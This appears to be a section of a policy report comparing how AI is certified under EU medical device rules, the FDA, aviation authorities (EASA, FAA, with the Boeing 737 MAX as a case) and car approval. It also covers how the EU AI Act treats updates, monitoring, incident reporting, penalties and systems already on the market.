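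The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) has four risk classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Tandem Health's *Why AI clinical decision support needs MDR Class IIa*, a vendor's explainer, points out that the class depends on a device's intended purpose and the harm it could do, and not on its technology. For most software the class comes from Rule 11, which considers the harm that decisions based on the output could cause:

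- Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default.
- It moves up to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery.
- It moves up to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm.
- Software that monitors the body is in class IIa, or IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger.
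- All other software is in class I.

The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which represents the member states, publishes guidance on the rule and revised it in June 2025, according to Emergo by UL (2025), a consultancy. Its examples include these:

| Software | Class | Notified body? |
|---|---|---|
| Calculates fertile days for someone trying to conceive | I | No |
| Ranks possible treatments for a doctor to consider | IIa | Yes |
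| Analyses a user's heartbeat and informs a doctor of abnormalities | IIb | Yes |
| Diagnoses acute stroke from scans, for decisions about treatment | III | Yes |

Rule 11 classifies software by how severe the harm could be, not how likely it is, so a stroke detector that is almost never wrong is still in class III. But the maker can influence the class through the software's intended purpose, because the guidance considers both how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software's output counts in the decision. Software that diagnoses a stroke is in class III, while software that only informs a neurologist about the same patient can be in class IIa. In a busy hospital at night, doctors may use both kinds of software in much the same way.

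### From the class to the certificate

Makers of devices in class IIa or higher must use a notified body. Makers of class I software declare conformity themselves, unless the device is sterile, has a measuring function or is a reusable surgical instrument.

The same threshold determines whether the device is high-risk under the AI Act. *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), the Medical Device Coordination Group's joint guidance on the two laws, endorsed by the AI Board, confirms that AI that is a medical device or a safety component of one is high-risk if the device needs a notified body. A lawyer quoted in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, published by RAPS (an association of regulatory professionals), summarises the high-risk group as "roughly Class IIa and above", plus most in vitro diagnostics (tests on samples such as blood). Being high-risk under the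 AI Act does not raise a device's class.

A hospital that builds a device for its own patients under the MDR's rules for in-house devices does not need a notified body, so the Medical Device Coordination Group does not count the AI as high-risk under Article 6(1). The hospital must justify why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs, and it can't pass the device on to another organisation. Even so, it could run its own stroke detector without any outside assessment, while a company selling the same software would have to go through the strictest procedure, although the risk to patients is the same.

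For a commercial device in class IIa or above, the manufacturer prepares a quality management system, technical documentation and a clinical evaluation, then applies to a notified body. The clinical evaluation of software usually has three parts. For the stroke detector, the manufacturer would show that the signs it looks for are associated with strokes, that it detects them accurately on scans, and that its results are useful for its intended patients. If the notified body is satisfied, it issues a certificate that lasts up to five years.

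A notified body can issue a certificate after reviewing the technical documentation for only some of the devices it covers. It must first assess at least one representative device in each category for class IIa, and at least one in each group of similar devices for class IIb. The Medical Device Coordination Group confirms that this sampling also applies to the AI Act's review of technical documentation. A company with five class IIa products in one category could therefore obtain a certificate covering all five after a review of one product's documentation. That may work for five sizes of the same catheter, but it works less well for five neural networks trained on different data, because good documentation for one is little evidence about the others.

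The AI Act will add to this procedure. According to the joint guidance, manufacturers must also validate a device's transparency, human oversight and robustness, and verify that it doesn't infringe fundamental rights. They can't use the AI Act's cybersecurity shortcut, because medical devices fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act.

The guidance is closer to the stronger reading of Article 13 on explanations. It states that manufacturers should make sure deployers can understand the "logic, limitations, and behaviour" of the AI, and that the conformity assessment must verify this. The guidance isn't binding, but a notified body will probably follow it, so a manufacturer whose AI produces a score without an explanation should expect questions.

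A stop button is a normal safety measure, but the Medical Device Coordination Group advises against allowing intervention during critical parts of an operation by a highly autonomous surgical robot. A surgeon who interrupts the robot halfway through a cut could put the patient in more danger than the robot would. The manufacturer has to determine in its risk assessment when stopping is safe.

### Will medical devices stay under the AI Act's direct rules?

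Medical devices are still in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, so the Act's requirements will apply to them directly from August 2028. There have been two attempts to move them to Section B.

The first was part of the negotiations on the July 2026 amendment. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), a campaign group's briefing from March, objected to a plan in two parliamentary committees to delete Section A. It argued that AI devices would keep the label "high-risk" but lose the obligations that give the label meaning. MedTech Europe, which represents manufacturers, wanted AI requirements written into device law so that companies would have a single procedure. It reports that the Council's preference for parallel requirements prevailed.

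The second attempt, still under way, is the Commission's proposal of 16 December 2025 to revise the device rules. *Medical devices*, a parliamentary briefing (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), links the proposal to an evaluation that found unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks. The proposal would move the device laws to Section B and change Rule 11 so that more software could fall into the lower classes.

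Parliament's health committee voted on 3 December 2026 for a version that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband, a German association whose members include notified bodies, complained the same day about exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks. Its members would lose business from fewer checks, but they also know how often they find faults. The Council adopted its own position on 8 December, according to the TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*, which welcomes progress on the reform but warns of lower safety requirements for AI. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text, so nothing has changed for manufacturers yet.

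Lawyers and assessors disagree about how much the move would reduce protection. The Petrie-Flom Center at Harvard Law School concludes that devices would no longer have to meet the high-risk requirements, although the Commission could add specific requirements later. A strategist at the notified body TÜV SÜD, quoted by RAPS, expects the AI requirements to move into the device laws. The law firm Hogan Lovells writes that the proposal is not deregulation.

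These views are compatible if the Commission promptly uses its power to write requirements, but it has no duty to do so. For machinery, the legislators required the Commission to write them by a fixed date, and they should do at least as much for medical devices. Patients would keep some protection from clinical evaluation and notified bodies, but they could lose the specific rules on training data, logs and human oversight. According to the joint guidance, device law does not explicitly address risks specific to AI.

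### Three routes to the US market

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a public authority, reviews most medical AI itself through three main routes. The fees below are the standard ones for the year to September 2026.

| Route | Which devices | What the manufacturer must show | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly moderate risk, with a similar device already on the market | "Substantial equivalence" to that device, called the predicate | $26,067 |
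| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, with no predicate | That general rules and special controls for this type of device make it reasonably safe and effective | $173,782 |
| Premarket approval | High risk | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, normally from clinical trials | $579,272 |

Substantial equivalence means the new device has the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the manufacturer must show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The manufacturer can often show this without a new clinical trial.

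IDx-DR shows how the De Novo and 510(k) routes connect. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a specialist. No such device existed, so its maker used the De Novo route. Michael Abràmoff and colleagues tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. They had set minimums of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity before the trial, and the device reached 87.2% and 90.7%. The FDA authorised it in April 2018. Two years later a competitor, EyeArt, obtained 510(k) clearance with IDx-DR as its predicate.

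That chain worked well because the special controls set for IDx-DR also required later devices of the same type to provide clinical data. Other chains are weaker. In 2023 Urs Muehlematter and colleagues traced the predicates of cleared AI devices and found that more than a third went back to devices without AI. An AI scan reader can count as equivalent to older image software and still fail in ways the older software could not, such as on images from an unfamiliar scanner.

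Since 2016, US law has excluded certain decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, and so from device review, if a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exclusion doesn't cover software that analyses medical images. The exclusion gives companies a reason to show their software's sources and reasoning, but it relies on doctors reading them. A doctor with ten minutes per patient may accept a recommendation without checking its basis, even though no regulator has reviewed the software.

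### How good is the evidence behind authorised devices?

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had about 1,250 entries in July 2025 and has grown since. The FDA cleared more than nine in ten of them through the 510(k) route, and about three-quarters are for radiology. The EU has no comparable official list.

Researchers who looked for the evidence behind these devices often found little:

- Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (2024) examined 521 authorised devices. They found no published clinical validation for 226 of them, or 43%. Only 22 had been through a randomised trial.
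- Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) read the FDA's public summaries for 692 devices. Just 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests, and fewer than a fifth reported their ages.
- Tinglong Dai and colleagues (2025) looked at recalls of 950 devices. Sixty of the devices, about 6%, had 182 recalls between them, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Devices without reported clinical validation had more recalls.

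The first two studies cover only public evidence. The FDA also receives confidential data, so a device with no published study may still have passed a serious test. But confidential data is little help to a hospital deciding whether the device will work on its own patients.

The recall study also has to be read with care, because a recall can be a software update, and a company that looks hard for faults will report more of them. The timing is still a bad sign, since better testing beforehand might have found the faults that appeared within months.

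Europe's requirement for an outside assessor hasn't guaranteed published evidence either. Kicky van Leeuwen and colleagues found in 2021 that 64 of 100 CE-marked AI products for radiology had no peer-reviewed evidence of their effectiveness. In a later survey of 173 products, about a third still had none. Many of the products in the first survey had reached the market under the older device law, which let makers assess most software themselves. Some of that software can stay on sale without an outside assessment until the end of 2028.

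Regulators have nevertheless let some devices work with very little supervision. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a class IIb certificate for ChestLink, which reports on chest X-rays without a radiologist if it is highly confident that they show nothing abnormal. It sends all other X-rays to a radiologist. This is a sensible way to limit the risk, though a radiologist might never check an X-ray that the software wrongly reports as normal.

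### Why aviation's software standards don't fit neural networks

Every new aircraft design needs a type certificate from an aviation authority, whether or not it contains AI. The manufacturer analyses how each function could fail and what would happen as a result. If a software failure could cause a crash, the software gets level A, the strictest of five levels. Software whose failure has no effect on safety gets level E.

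The usual software standard, known as DO-178C in the United States and ED-12C in Europe, sets 71 objectives for level A and 26 for level D. Its central idea is traceability. Suppose the system must warn the pilot if the aircraft is below 500 feet with its wheels up. Engineers break this requirement down into more detailed ones, write code for each, and link every piece of code to the requirement it serves. They must justify or remove any code that is not linked to a requirement.

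They then measure how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. At level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the result on its own. For the wheel warning, one test would change only the altitude and another only the position of the wheels.

A neural network that recognises runways in camera images could satisfy the rules on traceability and test coverage for its code and still mistake a motorway for a runway. The code mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and a handful of images will run every line of it. The network's behaviour comes from millions of parameters that it learned from examples. No engineer wrote a requirement for any of these parameters, and no single one represents a runway.

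The permitted failure rate is a further problem because, as Butler and Finelli showed, nobody can test long enough to demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours. For conventional software, aviation authorities rely instead on a disciplined development process, and they need a comparable process for training AI models.

### EASA's answer

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has worked on such a process since about 2020. It first sorts AI systems by how they share work with people:

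| Level | What the AI does | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Improves the information a person receives | Highlights other aircraft on a display |
| 1B | Helps a person choose | Suggests an airport for a diversion |
| 2A | Carries out tasks that a person assigns and monitors | Flies a route the pilot has approved |
| 2B | Works with a person towards a shared goal, adjusting the plan | Divides tasks with a single pilot in an emergency |
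| 3A | Decides and acts while a person supervises | Flies a drone that an operator can take over |
| 3B | Decides and acts without a person able to intervene | Flies a drone with no operator |

A system at a higher level needs more evidence about how people work with it. EASA assesses the danger of a failure separately from the level. A level 1B system that advises pilots on diversions could still contribute to a crash if it recommended a closed runway and a tired crew believed it.

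EASA calls its replacement for full traceability learning assurance. In the runway example, it would involve these steps:

1. Define what the network must do and the conditions in which it will do it.
2. Set requirements for the data, then collect, label and check the images.
3. Choose and train the network, keeping a record of each decision.
4. Test the trained network on separate images, including ones with rain, glare and other disturbances.
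5. Convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer and check that it still behaves the same way.
6. Check again that the data and tests covered all the requirements.

An assessor can trace a failure on snowy runways to a shortage of snowy images, even though nobody can trace it to a particular parameter. In a 2021 NASA talk, *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, Brat compared an early version of EASA's guidance with NASA's research on checking autonomous systems.

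The first step produces an operational design domain, the set of conditions for which the network is approved. For the runway detector, it might include daylight, paved runways, visibility above five kilometres and a particular camera. The aircraft must also detect when it is outside these conditions, because a network can assign high confidence to its output even when an image is unlike anything in its training data.

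A defined domain makes clear which flights the test results apply to, but it is hard to test completely. If a domain has ten conditions and engineers divide each into five ranges, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, combinations. Engineers have to choose which ones to test, and they may leave out a problematic one, such as low sun, wet tarmac and a nearby motorway.

EASA recognised this limit in its guidance and expected restrictions on using machine learning in software at the two strictest assurance levels. A manufacturer can rely less on the network by adding a conventional backup, such as a simple program that compares the detected runway with the aircraft's satellite position and warns the pilot if the two don't match.

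The guidance also distinguishes two kinds of explanation. Engineers, certifying authorities and accident investigators need to know why the network behaved as it did, and they have time to study it. They need recorded data and analysis tools to do this. Crew members need an explanation that is relevant to their task, easy to understand and early enough to act on. The system should also indicate how reliable its output is. For example, a pilot approaching the ground might need only "runway not confirmed, low sun", while an investigator would need the image and the network's response to it.

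### The rules so far, and what has been approved

EASA published its first formal proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers levels 1 and 2 and, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), includes supervised and unsupervised learning.

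The consultation lasted three months. Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to each part of aviation. The rules EASA intends to amend include those on pilots, air traffic controllers, aerodromes, ground equipment and drone traffic. A manufacturer can use the first proposal to plan its work, but it can't get a certificate by meeting a draft.

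The AI Act originally required the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account in rules on aircraft, air traffic management and drones. The July 2026 amendment extended this to seven more articles of the aviation regulation (reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*), which cover matters such as flight crew, airline operations and aerodromes.

EASA's framework sets objectives but leaves much of the engineering detail to industry. Two standards organisations, SAE International and EUROCAE, have been developing a joint standard to supply that detail since 2019. It is called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. They have postponed it several times, and it was still a draft in 2025. The first version focuses on supervised learning and models that stop learning before they enter service. If authorities accept the finished standard, as they accepted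 DO-178C, manufacturers could follow it instead of negotiating their own method for each project.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has been less ambitious. Its 2024 roadmap on AI safety proposes to work within existing aviation rules, start with low-risk uses and rely on industry standards where possible. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. The FAA can approve a particular version of a learned system, but a learning system could behave differently after approval. For now, the FAA deals with new technology project by project and can set special conditions when its rules don't cover a design.

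This approach lets the FAA gain experience before it writes general rules, but a company can't know in advance what evidence will be enough. EASA's approach is more predictable for companies, if EASA finishes the rules.

Aviation authorities have approved only modest uses of AI. Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first certified in 2020, can land a small aircraft if the pilot is incapacitated, but it follows conventional programmed logic. The collision-avoidance system ACAS X is closer to AI. Engineers used a computer to calculate the best advice for a huge number of situations and stored the results in tables, which authorities accept. The tables are fixed and engineers can inspect each entry, unlike the parameters of a neural network. No passenger-carrying airliner is publicly known to use a neural network to control a function whose failure could cause a crash.

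### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor activated MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down. The pilots tried to counteract it but lost control. MCAS did not use AI, but its certification shows the risk of letting manufacturers do much of the checking of their own systems.

The FAA lets approved manufacturers appoint their own employees to do certification work on its behalf. An international review in 2019 found that Boeing had about 1,500 people in this programme, while the FAA office overseeing them had about 45. The FAA delegates this work because the people who design an aircraft usually understand it best and the agency could not hire enough engineers to repeat all their work.

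With MCAS, the arrangement failed at several points, according to the final report of a US House of Representatives committee in 2020:

- Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development. It could move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6, and some of the FAA officials who relied on the earlier description didn't know about the change.
- MCAS took its information from one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.
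- Boeing assumed that pilots would react to a fault within seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds and called the result catastrophic.
- Boeing asked the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed.

In a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did work for the FAA, 39% reported perceiving undue pressure. They had to judge their employer's aircraft while it was trying to deliver them on time, and anyone who found a serious fault had to be willing to delay the company's most important product.

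The MCAS software did what its requirements specified, but the requirements were wrong, so better traceability would not have prevented the crashes. Testing the software alone does not reveal the mistaken assumption about pilots, or the similar assumption that a dispatcher will notice and correct a bad ranking.

The manual also matters, because the first crew had no reason to know that MCAS existed. Even a thorough explanation for engineers would not have reached them. EASA's separate objectives for crew address this problem, as long as the manufacturer can't remove a system from the manual to save on training.

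In December 2020 the US Congress passed a law that strengthened the FAA's oversight of these employees and banned interference with their work. The FAA must now review assumptions about how people will react before it delegates the approval of critical design features. The FAA should do this review itself, because a manufacturer that saves money by assuming pilots are alert has little incentive to test that assumption. In Europe, EASA also delegates work to design organisations it has approved, and chooses which of their findings to check itself based on the risk.

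### Medicine and aviation compared

| | Medical devices | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The intended purpose and the harm a wrong output could cause | Every aircraft design, with stricter rules for more dangerous failures |
| Main evidence | Results on patients or their data, plus a review of the development process | A controlled development process, plus analysis and tests |
| Explanation | In the EU, deployers must be able to interpret the output; in the US, a reviewable basis can exempt some software | Separate objectives for engineers and crew in EASA's framework |
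| Assessor | In the EU, a notified body that the maker chooses and pays; in the US, the FDA | A public authority, which delegates much of the work to the maker's employees |

The difference in evidence between medical devices and aircraft is partly justified. Doctors miss strokes too, so software that misses one in ten may still save lives if it catches some that they overlook. Airliners already have extremely few fatal accidents, and a new system that failed once in ten thousand flights would make them far more dangerous. Aviation can wait for better methods, but in medicine delay can also cause deaths.

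That argument supports authorising medical AI before it is perfect, but not without good clinical evidence. Without a comparison with doctors, nobody knows whether the software catches strokes that doctors miss or only the obvious ones.

Medicine could also borrow the operational design domain. Instructions for medical devices already describe the intended patients, but the software often can't detect when an image comes from an untested scanner or a patient unlike those in its training data. Requiring the software to detect the most likely of these cases and withhold a result would be useful and would cost much less than a new clinical trial. Aviation has more to learn from medicine's trials with ordinary users. A test with average pilots who didn't expect a fault might have exposed the danger of MCAS before anyone died.

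The table also shows why you can't reliably judge an assessor's independence by who it is. The FAA is a public authority that Boeing could not replace, yet Boeing's employees did much of the certification work. A notified body is separate from the manufacturer but depends on it for income. The FDA comes closest to being independent, because its own staff review the evidence and the manufacturer can't go to another assessor. However, FDA staff can only judge the evidence that the chosen route requires.

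### Road vehicles

The EU and the United States certify cars very differently. In the EU, a new type of car needs approval from a national authority, usually after tests by a technical service, and the approval is valid in every member state. For fully automated vehicles, rules from 2022 add an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, a review of its safety evidence, and tests on tracks and roads. In the United States, manufacturers certify to the government that their cars meet federal safety standards, which is self-assessment in this report's terms, and the regulator can order a recall later. EU car law is in Section B, so until the EU writes the AI Act's requirements into vehicle rules, an automated car has to pass a demanding vehicle approval but not the Act's own assessment. ERTICO, a European transport partnership, is therefore misleading when it lists vehicle safety components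 among the AI that must meet the high-risk obligations from August 2028.

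## What happens when a certified system changes or fails

A conformity assessment covers the version of a system that the assessor examined. The emergency-call company may later retrain its model, edit the prompt that tells a language model how to read a transcript, or find that its supplier has replaced the language model. After a year or two, the control room could be using software that is very different from the tested version.

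### Is it still the same system?

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes software that sorts patients in a hospital's emergency department into high and low priority. An outbreak of a respiratory disease hits older patients hardest, and the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month. It also adds a new type of explanation and fairness constraints on age, while the hospital's engineers make changes that the provider doesn't oversee. Accuracy stays stable, so the provider insists that the system is the same. Many of the doctors think it needs a new assessment.

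Ferrario would consider the changed system the same one only if it has the same function, must meet the same standards and meets them equally well. In this case, the new constraints and explanations changed the standards, and the retraining suggests that performance had declined. He therefore concludes that the assessed system no longer exists, unless the provider had planned for these changes.

Ferrario proposes measuring how well a system meets its standards by combining accuracy, safety, fairness and other qualities into a single score with a few levels. A drop to a lower level would prompt a new assessment, but small fluctuations would not, which would spare providers many needless assessments. However, the score could hide the failure that matters most. If the emergency-call software missed more heart attacks but explained its rankings better, its level might not change. The Act's technical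 requirements apply separately, so better explanations can't make up for poor accuracy. A separate limit for each quality would be safer.

### The test for a substantial modification

Under Article 3(23) of the AI Act, a change after release is a substantial modification if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the technical requirements or alters its intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment, even if only its current deployer will use it.

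The European Commission's *Recital 128* page supports the view that a change can "affect" compliance even if the system still meets the requirements. It covers changes that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. A provider could argue that only a change that makes the system fail the requirements counts, but that reading makes less sense because the provider would almost have to complete a new assessment to find out whether it needed one.

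Taken literally, though, the broader reading could cover nearly every update. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) takes a more practical test from the Commission's manual on product rules. Roughly, a change is substantial if it takes the product outside its original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk. The manual also lets the maker reuse tests and documents for anything the change doesn't affect, so a new assessment may be much cheaper than the first.

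The provider of a certified biometric system must tell its notified body about any change that could affect the system's compliance or intended purpose. According to the European Commission's text of Annex VII, the notified body then decides whether the system needs a new assessment or only a supplement to its certificate. The emergency-call company assesses its own software, so it makes this decision itself and has an incentive to call an update minor.

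A deployer that makes a substantial modification becomes the provider of the modified system under Article 25. If the control room's engineers retrain the ranking model on local calls, the control room may have to carry out the new assessment.

### Changes planned in advance

Under Article 43(4), a system that keeps learning after release can change without a new assessment if the provider determined the changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The article doesn't mention systems that stay fixed until an engineer retrains them. But the definition of "substantial modification" in Article 3(23) excludes planned changes to any system, so the emergency-call company should also be able to avoid a new assessment by planning its retraining in advance. Schnurr reads the Act this way, treating a vendor's routine update to a hospital risk score, made under a plan declared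 in advance, as probably not substantial.

The United States has a more developed version for medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued its final guidance on plans for AI devices two years later. A plan has three parts. The right-hand column shows what the emergency-call company might write if it used the same format.

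| Part | What the manufacturer sets out | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes it intends to make, and whether they will apply to every device or only to some | "We will retrain the model every six months on new calls from the same control rooms." |
| Modification protocol | How it will collect data, retrain, test and release each update, with pass marks | "We will release an update only if it recognises at least 95% of cardiac arrests in each language, on calls we have not used before." |
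| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and together with the others | "A model retrained after a flu epidemic may rank breathing problems too high." |

The FDA reviews the manufacturer's plan for future changes together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes listed in the plan without a new application, as long as it follows the plan's protocol and the device keeps its intended use. If an update fails the protocol's tests, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. A competitor that uses the device as its predicate, the basis for an equivalence claim, must compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, not with a later version updated under the plan. This prevents a chain of equivalence claims from being based on versions that no regulator has examined.

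By 2025, only a small minority of the AI devices on the FDA's list had such a plan. One likely reason is that manufacturers have to know years ahead what they will want to change. Many small software changes also never needed a new application, so a plan would save little work.

In the EU, a provider that assesses its own system also approves its own plan. It could write "performance may vary after updates" and later claim to have foreseen almost any change. An authority should reject such a plan, because the provider can't have assessed a change it never specified. Schnurr points out that providers can choose strategically how broad to make the initial assessment. A broad one takes more work at the start, since the provider needs evidence for every setting it wants to allow, but it makes later updates easier.

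### Five common changes

The Commission intends to publish guidelines on substantial modification, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. Until it does, these are the most likely answers for the emergency-call software:

| Change | New assessment? | Main reason | Doubtful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The control room raises the score at which a call counts as urgent from 60 to 70 | Yes, unless the provider assessed that setting | The software will miss more emergencies | Yes, if the effect is small |
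| The company retrains the model on last year's calls | No, if it planned this and the results stay within its limits | The purpose and the kind of data are the same | Yes, if it had no plan |
| The company replaces the underlying language model | Usually yes | The old tests don't show how the new model behaves | Yes, for a minor new version |
| The company adds a language | Yes, unless the assessment covered it | Both the conditions of use and the accuracy change | Hardly |
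| The company sells to another EU country with the same language | Usually no | The CE mark is valid throughout the EU | Yes, if callers speak or describe symptoms differently |

The new threshold may change the system's risks, even though it looks like the smallest change because nobody touches the code or the model. Schnurr makes this point about a similar case, in which an employer lowers the cut-off for a shortlist through a settings screen. If the higher threshold reduced the share of cardiac arrests that the software marks as urgent from 95% to 90%, the software would miss 45 more a year in a city with 900 arrests. The company could avoid the problem by testing a range of thresholds before release and making the software reject any value outside it.

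Retraining is harder to classify, because the average result can improve while the result for one group gets worse. Schnurr thinks routine updates should generally not count as substantial, since frequent updating is normal in software and providers might otherwise stop improving their systems. That is reasonable if the provider checks the results for each group separately before every release, because otherwise it can't know that the update was routine.

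Whether replacing a system's language model counts as a substantial modification depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated the replacement. A plan to adopt "any future model that passes our tests" would stretch the idea of a planned change, since nobody can assess the risks of a model that doesn't exist yet. A company whose supplier can change the model without notice might also make a substantial modification without realising it.

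Selling the system in a new country matters mainly if it changes the intended purpose, which includes the conditions of use. Schnurr considers it fairly clear that moving from one use listed in Annex III to another is a substantial modification, but unclear how far a provider can expand within a single listed use. If the documentation says the software is for "emergency calls in German", a sale to Austria probably doesn't change the purpose. The company has a weaker case for saying the purpose is unchanged if the documentation describes software for a German control room with German dispatch codes.

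### Small changes and connected systems

If twelve updates each lowered the share of cardiac arrests recognised by half a percentage point, the share would fall from 98% to 92%, although no single update would look substantial. Schnurr suggests the Commission consider a periodic check on whether small updates have added up to a substantial modification, but he warns that this would add to providers' work. Comparing each new version with the one originally assessed, instead of with the previous version, would catch most of this drift with little extra work.

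A system can also get worse when nobody changes it. In Schnurr's hospital example, software on the ward sets its alarm limits partly from a risk score that another vendor's software calculates before surgery. An update that improves the score may still cause the ward software to miss patients who are deteriorating. It's unclear which vendor should notice the problem, and the hospital may be the only one that knows the systems are connected.

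### When a certificate ends

Under the European Commission's *Article 44*, a notified body's certificate lasts at most five years for AI in regulated products and four years for uses in Annex III, which in practice means biometrics. The provider can renew it after a reassessment. Annex VII doesn't specify how often the notified body must audit the provider in the meantime.

If the notified body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline the body sets. The body might, for instance, restrict a face recognition system to indoor use if the system fails in poor light. The provider can appeal the decision.

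Article 45 of the Act (European Union, 2024) requires notified bodies to tell each other about certificates they have refused, suspended or withdrawn. This makes it harder for a provider to take a rejected system to a more lenient assessor.

A certificate can also be at risk if the notified body that issued it loses its designation as an assessor. Article 36 of the European Union's AI Act requires the body to inform its customers within ten days. Their certificates can remain valid for nine months if the national authority confirms that the systems pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them.

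These rules don't apply to self-assessed systems:

| Rule | System with a notified body's certificate | Self-assessed system |
|---|---|---|
| New assessment after a substantial modification | Yes | Yes |
| Expiry date | Yes | No |
| Periodic outside audits | Yes | No |
| Suspension or withdrawal of the certificate | Yes | No certificate to withdraw, but an authority can order the system off the market |
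| Monitoring after release | Yes | Yes |
| Serious-incident reports | Yes | Yes |
| Fines | Yes | Yes |

The emergency-call company could therefore still rely on a 2028 assessment in 2040 if it never substantially modified the software. Callers, illnesses and medical advice will have changed by then, so the monitoring has to be good enough to show how those changes affect the software's performance.

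### Monitoring and incident reports

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, and to check whether it still complies. The emergency-call company will need the control room's help, and a legal basis for using the patients' data, to compare its rankings with hospitals' later diagnoses.

The Act originally called for a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. The 2026 amendment replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The legislators explain in the preamble (Future of Life Institute copy) that providers needed flexibility to design monitoring that suits their organisation. Providers will have only three months between the September deadline and the start of the rules for Annex III.

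Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happened. It must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The outer limits run from the day it learns of the incident:

- 2 days for a widespread infringement, or for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
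- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for other serious incidents, such as serious harm to someone's health or a breach of fundamental-rights law.

Harm counts even if the system led to it only indirectly, as when a wrong ranking delays an ambulance and the patient dies. A control room that identifies such a case must immediately tell the company and then the authority. The company must investigate, but until it has informed the authority, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. If it keeps a copy of the version involved, it could fix the fault quickly without destroying the evidence. Most of these incidents involving medical devices are reported under device law instead.

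Reports about systems that the AI Office supervises go to the Office, which must pass the information to the authority in the provider's home country. The amendment doesn't expressly require the Office to tell the authority in the country where the person died. That omission seems unwise, because that authority may be best placed to warn other control rooms.

### Penalties

A provider that breaches its main obligations faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The fine for giving authorities or notified bodies false information is up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, again whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, and the 2026 amendment extended this rule to small mid-caps. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million now faces a fine of at most €3 million for breaching its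 main obligations, instead of €15 million.

A company with no monitoring system or reporting procedure breaches Article 17 on quality management, which is one of those main obligations. If a company has a procedure but reports a death three weeks late, the penalty is less clear and may depend on national law, because Article 73 isn't on the list of breaches with EU-wide maximum fines. But the amendment lets the AI Office fine the companies it supervises up to the higher maximum for any breach, including late reporting. The Office can also add daily penalties until a company makes a correction it has ordered.

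### Systems already on the market

Article 111 exempts systems released before the high-risk rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption covers the duties to monitor systems and report incidents, so authorities may learn least about the systems that nobody has assessed. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, but a bank's credit-scoring software has no such deadline.

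The Act's original preamble treats a "significant change" as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. The comparison is awkward for exempt systems, which never had an initial assessment that could show which changes their providers had planned. Those providers would be unwise to assume that regular retraining doesn't count as a significant change just because they have always done it.

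The exemption covers every unit of the same "type and model", a concept that is easier to apply to lifts than to software. Ferrario argues that the Act has no criterion for when two stand-alone systems count as the same. If the emergency-call company sold a German version of its system in 2027 and released a Danish one in 2028, it might argue that they are one model with two language settings. An authority could reply that the Danish version was trained on different data and was not on the market before 2028.

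The rule rewards companies for releasing products early, even unfinished ones. It also discourages them from making major improvements, which could end the exemption. Customers may be left with older software that nobody has assessed and that its maker is reluctant to update.

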